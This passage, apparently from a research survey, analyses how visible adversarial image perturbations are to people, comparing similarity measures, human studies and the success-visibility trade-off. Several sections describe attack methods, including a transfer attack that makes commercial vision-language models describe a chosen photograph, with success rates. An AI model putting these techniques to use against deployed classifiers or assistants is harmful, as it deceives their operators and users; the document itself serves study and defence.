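| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp distance | values at the same position | arrangement, texture, harmless shifts |
| Perceptual colour distance | colours at the same position | arrangement, texture, harmless shifts |
| SSIM | brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | harmless rotations, changes of identity |
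| LPIPS | a neural network's internal responses | whatever that network treats differently from people |

Perceptual colour distance is the Euclidean distance between two colours in a space such as CIELUV, which ReColorAdv uses:

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δu² + Δv²)

L is lightness, and u and v describe the hue and strength of the colour. The two 8-level steps above become about 3.9 units of lightness for the dark pixel and 2.9 for the bright one. This corrects for brightness and colour, but it still treats each pixel separately.

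The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares matching windows a and b of the two images, using their means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_ab:

SSIM = (2μ_aμ_b + C₁)/(μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁) × (2σ_aσ_b + C₂)/(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂) × (σ_ab + C₃)/(σ_aσ_b + C₃)

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and the constants keep the denominators away from zero. The score for a picture is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1. If an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels, SSIM with the usual constants falls to about 0.48 in a perfectly flat window but only to 0.98 in a textured window whose standard deviation is 40 before the attack. SSIM therefore partly accounts for the way texture hides noise, which no ℓp norm does.

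A similarity score can still be badly wrong. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) includes a slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse that scores only 0.36 against the original. In another example, two portraits with different faces score 0.95, while one of the portraits scores 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

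Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network. At every position in every layer, the program scales the list of responses to length 1, so that their pattern counts and their overall strength does not. It then adjusts for the size of each layer, joins everything into one long vector φ, and computes:

LPIPS(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version also weights the responses to fit human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses the unweighted version.

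### Testing the measures against human judgement

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small ℓp distance guarantees that people will see the same object. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images from ten options. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw images altered to fool a network. The third group saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well.

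| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Participants | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network | Accuracy, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1, about 25/255 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ2 comparison is the best controlled. Both sets of altered images were at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals, and Sharif and colleagues made them in the same way, except that they started one set from images with high SSIM and the other from images with low SSIM. The arrangement of the noise alone lowered accuracy by 32 points. For ℓ0, a member of the team edited the digits by hand, and people were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as other people were about the unedited digits. Many of the edited digits had presumably become different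 digits and so would not count as adversarial examples.

However, the budgets were large. The ℓ2 distance was twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance was about three times the usual limit of 8/255. The study also measured how people labelled the images rather than whether they noticed the change, and people can notice noise that is far too weak to change their label.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, measured visibility directly. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, and 18 people rated each of the 360 results beside its original, from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure puts the images in the same order as the ratings:

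| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 |
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 |

In the test by Fezza and colleagues, ℓ2 ranked the images better than SSIM did, although SSIM was slightly ahead on linear correlation (0.936 to 0.914). This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that ℓp norms are unsuitable. Only ℓ∞ did badly, probably because a single extreme pixel can determine it. The test was also easy. The distortions ranged from invisible to severe, and all six attacks added noise to pixels, so a measure could score well just by separating faint noise from heavy noise.

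Sen and colleagues used a harder test, comparing quite different kinds of change that were each just visible to people. A good measure would give them all about the same value. Neither SSIM nor any ℓp norm did, though the ℓ3 norm, which almost nobody uses for attacks, came closest.

They also tried measuring visibility as the distance between responses in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. On the macaw photograph, just-noticeable PGD noise had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. But they had computed the PGD noise to fool Inception V3, so it was bound to change that network's responses more than its visibility would suggest. The result is stronger evidence against measuring visibility with the network under attack than against using network distances in general.

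*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports better results for LPIPS, calculated with a separate network, AlexNet. The study collected about 14,000 same-or-different judgements on 2,800 image pairs, from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Each attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called "different". Even a network with random weights did better than ℓ2. But this correlation is between averages, so LPIPS may rank attacks well and still fail to predict whether people will notice a particular altered photograph.

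Jordan and colleagues used LPIPS and SSIM in place of human participants. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist both noise and warping, and measured the average distortion, with LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100:

| Noise limit | Warp limit | Network accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
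| 8/255 | 0.4 pixels | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a slight warp to the noise made the attack stronger and reduced distortion as measured by both LPIPS and SSIM. Jordan and colleagues describe such combined attacks as harder to perceive, but nobody tested this with human viewers under controlled conditions. The differences in LPIPS and SSIM are also small, and SSIM is known to handle small shifts in position poorly.

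### Whether adversarial changes influence people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for networks also push human judgement towards the wrong class. They computed targeted perturbations on ten networks, after adding a layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut off further processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, large enough for the perturbations to be visible.

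As a control, other images carried the same perturbation upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its match with the image. People made more errors with the upright perturbation, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) according to a later analysis of this experiment. In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". With a perturbation budget of 40/255, they chose the targeted class more than half the time.

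These results apply only to brief views of visibly altered pictures. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the correct object. The upside-down control is also imperfect, because upright noise may happen to cover the parts of an animal that identify it. When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, their error rate was still 13.5% with upright noise and 8.9% with the control.

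In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a network had classified images. In their first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one for each of 48 synthetic patterns that the network had classified as familiar objects. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The patterns had no perturbation budget because they were not made from original photographs. In a later experiment, another 200 people saw handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered and had to pick a digit other than the original. For 73% of the images, they chose the network's wrong answer more often than chance.

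These experiments test whether people can guess a machine's error, not whether they make the same error themselves or overlook a change. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) attribute much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, made easier by the short list of answers. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

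The best evidence that perturbations at ordinary budgets influence human perception comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The study used ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, with no limit on viewing time. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one version pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Since both pictures showed the same omelette, its true class could not decide the answer.

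At a budget of 2 levels, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, a tiny but statistically reliable effect. The average over all four budgets was 55–57%. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose the same version 85.3% of the time.

Participants made few labelling errors in a separate task with single images, even with noise of 16 levels, so the experiment does not show that people mistake omelettes for cats. It also does not show that the noise biased people without their noticing, because a choice between two pictures does not reveal whether the person saw the noise. Participants probably did not see it at 2 levels, but many probably did at 16.

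### What a sound visibility study needs

Careless participants make an attack look less visible than it is, because someone who clicks at random in a two-way choice is right only half the time. To screen them out, Sen and colleagues mixed four trials with an obvious change into the real ones and kept only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four. Veerabadran and colleagues included similar checks in every session. Pairs of identical images show how often people report a difference that is not there.

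The number of images matters as well as the number of people. Sen and colleagues used three photographs, which is enough to refute a general rule about norms but not to set a perturbation limit that people won't notice in other images.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that people cannot see the change, though it is commonly treated as proof. Suppose participants give 100 independent answers about which of two images is altered, and 53 are right. An ordinary test finds no significant difference from 50%, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 61%, so the data are compatible with both pure guessing and a change that people can often see.

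An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that people don't notice the change. Before collecting data, the researchers state the largest difference they would consider negligible. They may claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that tolerance. The result above fails this test with a tolerance of five percentage points either side of 50%. If 5,200 of 10,000 answers were right, the interval would run from 51.2% to 52.8%, so people would be doing better than chance, but by less than the tolerance.

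If people are guessing, an equivalence test needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within five percentage points of the guessing rate, and about 5,400 to show that it is within two. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so a study that collects several from each person needs more.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* reports that people preferred its texture-attacked images to the originals 43.3% of the time, and concludes that they had a hard time telling the two apart. But it describes 600 image pairs per attack, each shown to at least ten viewers. With 6,000 independent answers, 43.3% would be about ten standard errors below the 50% expected if people couldn't tell the images apart, so they did notice a difference to some extent. Whether a gap of 6.7 points is small enough to ignore depends on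 a tolerance that the paper does not state. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) does state its tolerance, allowing the average ratings of altered and original images to differ by at most 0.2 points.

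## How attack success trades off against visibility

A larger perturbation budget usually lets an attack succeed on more images but makes its changes easier to see. Guo and colleagues describe balancing success against visibility as the challenge in designing an attack. The difficulty depends mostly on the target. An attacker who has the weights of an undefended network can achieve both with little conflict, but against a defended or unknown model, the attacker often has to choose between a higher success rate and less visible changes.

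### Success as a function of the budget

For each image x that a model classifies correctly, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on exactly those images for which d(x) ≤ ε, so its success rate over N images is:

S(ε) = (number of images with d(x) ≤ ε) / N

Suppose d(x) is 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 brightness levels for five images. The ideal attack then succeeds on 60% of them at both 3/255 and 5/255, and on 100% at 12/255. S(ε) can never fall as ε grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by 1 − S(ε), so it can never rise as ε grows.

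A real attack finds perturbations no smaller than d(x), so its curve lies on or below the ideal one. The curve may also fall as the budget grows. FGSM, for example, moves every value by the full ε, so it can overshoot a region of the wrong class that a smaller step would have reached. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the plot until success reaches 100%. Any working attack should reach that level when perturbation size is unlimited, since it could turn the image into one of another class. A curve that levels off below 100% therefore suggests a faulty attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used whole curves to compare 15 attacks on 16 defended models, because results at a few chosen budgets can be incomplete.

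For a single image, raising the budget beyond d(x) does not make the attack more successful, but it can make the model more confident in the wrong label. Cinà and colleagues therefore write every attack as one problem with two competing aims: a confident error and a small perturbation.

### Undefended models fail at budgets people rarely notice

In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a direct PGD attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on every image at 4/255. The earlier linear example suggests why such a small change is enough. With 3,072 inputs, the attacker had to move every value by about 2.5/255 to change the label. If the model had 150,528 inputs, with the same margin and the same Euclidean length of weights, the absolute weights would add up to seven times as much, and a change of about 0.36/255 would be enough. Real networks are not linear, but they also add up many small effects.

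*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* found that casual viewers seldom notice noise of 4/255 in one-second comparisons. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a similar result for photographs of faces. Volunteers choosing from three answers identified the altered image 35% of the time at 4/255, which is close to chance, and 88% of the time at 16/255. The noise in that study was meant to stop image generators from imitating a person, not to fool a classifier, so its pattern may differ. The study with bird photographs found that people who know what to look for do better.

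### Defended models

After adversarial training, an attack needs a larger perturbation to reach the same success rate. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, adversarial training cut the success of the direct attack on ResNet-50 to 32.2% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. To fool the model on most of the remaining images, an attacker needs either a better search method or a larger perturbation, which people notice more often.

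Attack success rises faster with the perturbation budget against some defences than against others. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models, one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against ℓ∞ only. Their ℓ2 curves cross, so one model is more robust at the standard budget of 0.5 and the other at larger budgets. Which defence is better can therefore depend on how visible an attacker is willing to make the perturbation.

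### Unknown models: M-Attack-V2

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights also has to make larger changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their targeted transfer attack, M-Attack-V2, alters one photograph so that the model describes a different, chosen photograph. Since these models produce text rather than class labels, they use another AI model to judge whether the description matches the chosen photograph in meaning.

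The attacker uses four public image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers representing its content:

maximise the average similarity between f(crop of x + δ) and f(chosen photograph), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

At each of 300 steps, M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten random crops of the altered image. An earlier version, M-Attack, used one crop per step. Gradients from successive crops were almost perpendicular, even where the crops overlapped, so the steps did little to reinforce each other. M-Attack-V2 also aims at two extra photographs similar to the chosen target and carries gradients over from earlier steps.

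| | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| Success on GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Success on GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Success on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Success on Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Altered images that people flagged | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

On four of the five models, the attack rarely worked at the budget that succeeded on every image against the ordinary ResNet-50. The two tasks are not equally hard, since making a model describe a chosen picture is a targeted goal. The exact rates are also uncertain, as they come from 100 image pairs. In the main comparison, the same attack at 16/255 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. The rise from 4/255 to 8/255 is much larger than this variation.

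For the last row, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images as "perturbed" or "clean". Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images pass human inspection at 16/255. This figure understates how visible the changes were, because participants were reluctant to call any image perturbed. They wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images at 16/255 and 6.9% at 8/255. Across both kinds of image, they labelled about 70% correctly at 16/255 and 60% at 8/255, compared with 50% for guessing.

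A second study compared four attacks, all with the same budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed:

| Attack | Flagged | Average change per value | Success on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8/255 | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0/255 | 11% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7/255 | 60% |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7/255 | 40% |

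The researchers told participants that half of the 40 images were perturbed, but all of them were. Each participant had to pick 20, so the four rates average 50% by design. The rates rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one, and the 32% here is not comparable with the 42% above.

The ranking still matters, because the two least visible attacks were also the two most successful. A larger budget makes a given attack both stronger and more visible, but a badly designed attack can be both weak and easy to see. The average change to the images explains part of the difference in visibility, but not why people flagged AnyAttack more often than SSA-CWA, which changed the images more. The arrangement of the noise probably mattered too.

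### Changes that must survive compression or printing

Websites often compress uploaded photographs as JPEGs, which discards fine detail that people are unlikely to miss and can also discard a faint perturbation. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested four score-based black-box attacks that made a network label cats as dogs. They counted an attack as surviving if compression lowered the network's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05. They also asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

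| Attack | How it changes the image | Survived JPEG | Rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | adds wave patterns, mostly broad ones | 1.3% | 82.3% |
| ECLIPSE | follows a blurred gradient estimate | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| SimBA | changes single pixel values | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| Square Attack | changes whole squares | 15.3% | 8.9% |

The least visible attack survived compression least often. But SimBA survived compression poorly and was also easy to see, so poor survival doesn't guarantee low visibility. The two tests also used different ℓ∞ limits, about 25/255 for compression and 13/255 for the pictures people rated.

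Panebianco and colleagues, who designed ECLIPSE, say it succeeds in 89% of cases after compression, but they count any image that lost less than 0.3 in confidence as a success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as confidence in the wrong label passes 0.5, so even the median loss of 0.15 may be enough to undo the error. The 18.7% in the table is therefore the safer figure.

A cleaner test of the trade-off compares ECLIPSE with and without its blurring step. Blurring raised survival from 0.7% to 18.7%, but more than half of the participants found the blurred version more visible. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels change together, and JPEG preserves such changes better, but people also see them more easily.

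A large budget also helps an attack survive defences. At 16/255, JPEG compression lowered M-Attack-V2's success only from 99% to 97% on the older model GPT-4o, and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A diffusion-based purifier reduced success on GPT-4o much more, to 72% at a mild setting and 7% at a strong one. Zhao and colleagues did not report these tests at smaller budgets, where one would expect compression to matter more.

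Printing a pattern and photographing it loses more detail than compression does. Averaging the gradient over many simulated conditions also rules out faint changes that work under only one of them. Panebianco and colleagues left printed examples to future work, so their results do not show how much more visible a printed attack has to be.

### SCOOTER: six attacks on a defended model

SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, is the largest study to measure both success and visibility. They tested six unrestricted attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, against a ResNet-50 with adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. They ran each attack on 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly.

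The study had 346 participants, with 50 to 74 for each attack. Each person passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images were used to check that participants were paying attention. Participants did not necessarily see both the real and altered versions of the same photograph, so they had to judge each picture on its own.

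| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

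NCF recolours each part of a picture, often with strong and implausible colours. AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and deforms parts of the background. AdvPP's altered pictures also made people less sure about the real ones, which they gave a mean rating of only 0.59.

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test, which allowed a difference of at most 0.2 points. Even AdvPP had a difference of 1.11 points. Participants had seen examples of altered images and knew that some of the photographs were altered, so people who are not looking for changes would probably notice fewer.

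In Fazlija and colleagues' data on six attacks, the more successful attacks tended to make pictures look more altered, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. The correlation is 0.71 if visibility is measured instead by the difference between the ratings of real and altered pictures. This is weak evidence, because with only six attacks, a rank correlation at least as strong as 0.83, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time even if success and visibility were unrelated. The data are therefore too few to establish a trade-off, but they do not support the paper's conclusion that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility.

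They also compared human ratings with how many other networks each image fooled, and found almost no correlation. This result measures transfer to networks the attacks were not aimed at, so it does not settle the question about the intended target.

Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. Each attack ran with one set of parameters, so SCOOTER gives one point per attack rather than a trade-off curve. The study also used only the images on which an attack had succeeded, about 2,730 for NCF and about 240 for AdvPP. A weak attack succeeds mainly on the easiest photographs, where a small change may be enough. AdvPP might look more altered if it had to fool the model as often as NCF did.

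Eight automatic measures gave almost the reverse of the human ranking. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the attacks on each measure and added up the points. NCF, which people rated worst, came first with 31 points, while AdvPP had 17 and ACA 11. NCF did especially well on the Fréchet distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. This distance comes out too large when one set is small, and the attacks with fewer successful images generally scored worse on it, so sample size may explain part of NCF's lead. TOPIQ, which compares each altered image with its original, agreed best with people, but its rank correlation with their ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3.

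### Latent Transfer Attack

Transfer attacks on undefended networks leave more room for differences in design. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, plotted attack success directly against human judgement. Their attack, LTA, encodes a photograph with part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It then changes the code z, which the decoder G turns back into a picture:

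minimise −(average over t of J(t(G(z)), y)) + λ · (average excess of pixel changes over ε)

Each t is a random resizing and cropping, and J is the loss of a substitute classifier. Every ten steps, the attack also slightly blurs the change to the code. Eight participants saw 50 images from each attack and 50 unaltered images, one at a time, and judged whether each was original or modified. The success rates are averages over nine networks, including the substitute, ResNet-50.

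| Images | Average success | Judged original |
|---|---|---|
| LTA | 89.9% | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 57.0% |
| Unaltered | – | 91.5% |

LTA was much more successful than GI-FGSM and about equally visible. DiffAttack was far less visible than the others and also the least successful. With only eight participants, small differences mean little, but the gap between DiffAttack and the rest is too large to be chance if their answers are typical. DiffAttack's images looked much more altered in SCOOTER, where their mean rating was −1.39. This is probably partly because SCOOTER used a defended target, but the questions and participants also differed.

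LTA had an advantage that the table does not show. Its limit of 16/255 is only a penalty, and the attack can exceed it. The average signal-to-noise ratio that Shaar and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per value. That is more than a strict limit of 16/255 would allow even if every pixel changed by the maximum. They also tested LTA with some of its parts removed:

| Version | Average success | LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) | Typical change per value |
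|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 0.118 | 13/255 |
| Optimising the code, with blurring | 82.0% | 0.204 | 18/255 |
| Full LTA | 89.9% | 0.235 | 20/255 |
| Optimising the code, no blurring | 96.8% | 0.369 | 26/255 |
| Full LTA without blurring | 98.2% | 0.381 | 26/255 |

Attack success and distortion rise together from row to row, and adding optimisation steps also increases both. Encoding and decoding an image noticeably changes its pixels even without an attack, so this approach is poorly suited to very small distortion budgets.

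### Reducing visibility at a given success rate

The simplest way to improve the trade-off is to use a better search. M-Attack needed a budget of 16/255 to reach 40% success on GPT-6 Astra, while M-Attack-V2 reached 44% at 8/255. M-Attack-V2 takes more computing time because it processes many crops at each step.

Other methods keep the search but change what counts as a small perturbation. The attacker gives each pixel value a weight wᵢ, which is high where people notice changes easily, and limits the weighted size:

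maximise g·δ subject to Σ wᵢδᵢ² ≤ ε²

For a linear loss with slopes gᵢ, the best change δᵢ is proportional to gᵢ/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on value i. Suppose two values have equal slopes of 1 and weights of 4 and 1. To raise the loss by 1, an ordinary ℓ2 attack changes both by 0.5, while the weighted attack changes them by 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted attack has a 20% smaller weighted size but a 17% larger ℓ2 norm. A less visible attack may therefore have a larger ℓp norm than a more visible one.

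The weights can be low in grass or fur, where texture hides changes, and high in a clear sky. This leaves the attacker less of the image to change, and very little if the picture is mostly sky. If flat areas cover 60% of a picture and the attacker leaves them alone, the rest must change 2.5 times as much to have the same effect, assuming equal slopes everywhere.

A minimum-change attack can minimise a perceptual colour distance instead of ‖δ‖, which allows larger changes to colours that people distinguish poorly. Fazlija and colleagues consider limits on such distances more promising than ℓp norms but argue that any limit still makes the attack less effective. JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so compression is likely to weaken fine colour noise.

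**Low frequencies.** A low-frequency change varies slowly across the picture, like a soft shadow, while a high-frequency change varies from pixel to pixel. People can miss a large change if it is smooth enough, as Sen and colleagues found with a uniform shift in brightness. Smooth changes may also transfer better. Shaar and colleagues found that LTA's perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, which they credit for its success on vision transformers and against defences that clean the image. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, LTA's average success rate against five defences was 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the next best attack, though LTA's larger pixel changes probably helped.

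An attacker who keeps to low frequencies gives up the fine patterns that fool a known network most efficiently, and must make larger changes to compensate. These changes can still be visible, since people judged 81% of LTA's images to be modified. They can also fail after compression, as nearly all of SimBA-DCT's mostly low-frequency attacks did after JPEG.

**Sparse placement** leaves most pixels untouched, but the attacker must change the rest by more. In the linear example, an attacker who changes only 31 of the 3,072 values, about 1%, has to move each by about 247/255, almost the full range from black to white. Real networks are more sensitive to some pixels than others, so targeting the most sensitive ones reduces the change needed, but those pixels may lie where people look. ECLIPSE uses a second network to find the regions that matter most to the classifier. This reduced the median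 number of queries from 9,880 to 8,125, but more than 60% of participants saw no difference in visibility.

Choosing a patch's location by how noticeable it will be to people can work much better. *IAP* (2025) describes a patch attack that takes visibility into account both when placing the patch and when optimising its contents. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning correctly picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a patch made with ordinary PGD. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% is not comparable with a guessing rate of 50%. A patch this faint lacks the bold colours that help an ordinary adversarial sticker still work after being printed and photographed.

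## Why imperceptible changes still matter

Most published attacks are allowed to change an image only slightly, and researchers often justify this limit by assuming that an attacker must avoid notice. Critics argue that real attackers rarely need invisible changes and seldom compute gradients. If they are right, a classifier's resistance to faint noise is poor evidence of its security, although faint noise could still matter for other reasons.

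### Whether attackers need invisibility

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need a change that people cannot tell from the original. They found none. They sorted attackers by what they can submit to the model:

| Rule for the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
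|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | a given image, with changes nobody can detect | none found |
| Content-preserving | a given image, with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | anything that looks genuine to a person | a disguise that gets past security guards |
| Content-constrained | anything that carries the required content | spam, malware |
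| Unconstrained | anything at all | a fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

A subtler change often has benefits for an attacker, such as deniability or delayed detection. But if it fails, the attacker can usually make a more visible change or start from a different image. The standard motivating examples also have simpler alternatives. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A driver who alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera may only cause a person to review the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well works better.

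An attacker can sometimes succeed without changing an image. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary images and the attacker may submit any of them, finding an error takes about 20 attempts on average. A defence that raises the error rate to 10% reduces this to about 10. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Many of the defences they reviewed made it easier by lowering accuracy on unmodified images.

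Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easy they are to find, how reliably an attacker can repeat them and whether other models share them. FGSM finds errors in most undefended models with a single formula. Goodfellow also thought that the value of a defence depends on how often attackers appear. A defence improves overall accuracy only if the share of attacked inputs exceeds:

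loss in clean accuracy / (loss in clean accuracy + gain in robust accuracy)

If a defence lowers clean accuracy by 6 points and raises robust accuracy by 44 points, it improves overall accuracy when more than 12% of inputs are attacks. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defence was better than no defence only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. These calculations treat all errors as equally serious, which they often are not.

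### What known attackers did

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff therefore give adversarial defences low priority. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

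Researchers studied a commercial detector that uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, according to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025). The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, not optimisation.

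These figures do not give a reliable rate. The talk mentions about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers closely examined only a small subset of the rest, so the 100 pages may be a sample rather than a full count.

Strong attacks are also unlikely to appear among the uncertain pages. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that blocks pages that closely resemble a known brand's site but aren't the real one, lets through pages with low scores, and sends only the cases in between to human analysts. An attacker who used gradients well could lower a page's score enough that no analyst would see it. The phishing data show that simple methods can work, but they don't rule out that someone uses better ones.

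Simple methods may also take attackers less time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own expertise. Most papers on black-box attacks count queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time. The paper's conclusion does not seem outdated, since *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for attacks on network intrusion detectors.

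Attacks on face recognition have been cruder still. According to NIST, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* quotes a description of one wig as "cartoonish" and suggests that human reviewers might have stopped the fraud. The man was sentenced to 6.75 years in prison for this and a related fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*).

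The wig case is only loosely an adversarial example. The fake licences showed the man's own face, so software that compared his face with the licence might have matched them correctly, and the mistake may have been to accept the fake licence as genuine.

### A model that fails at a small budget fails at every larger one

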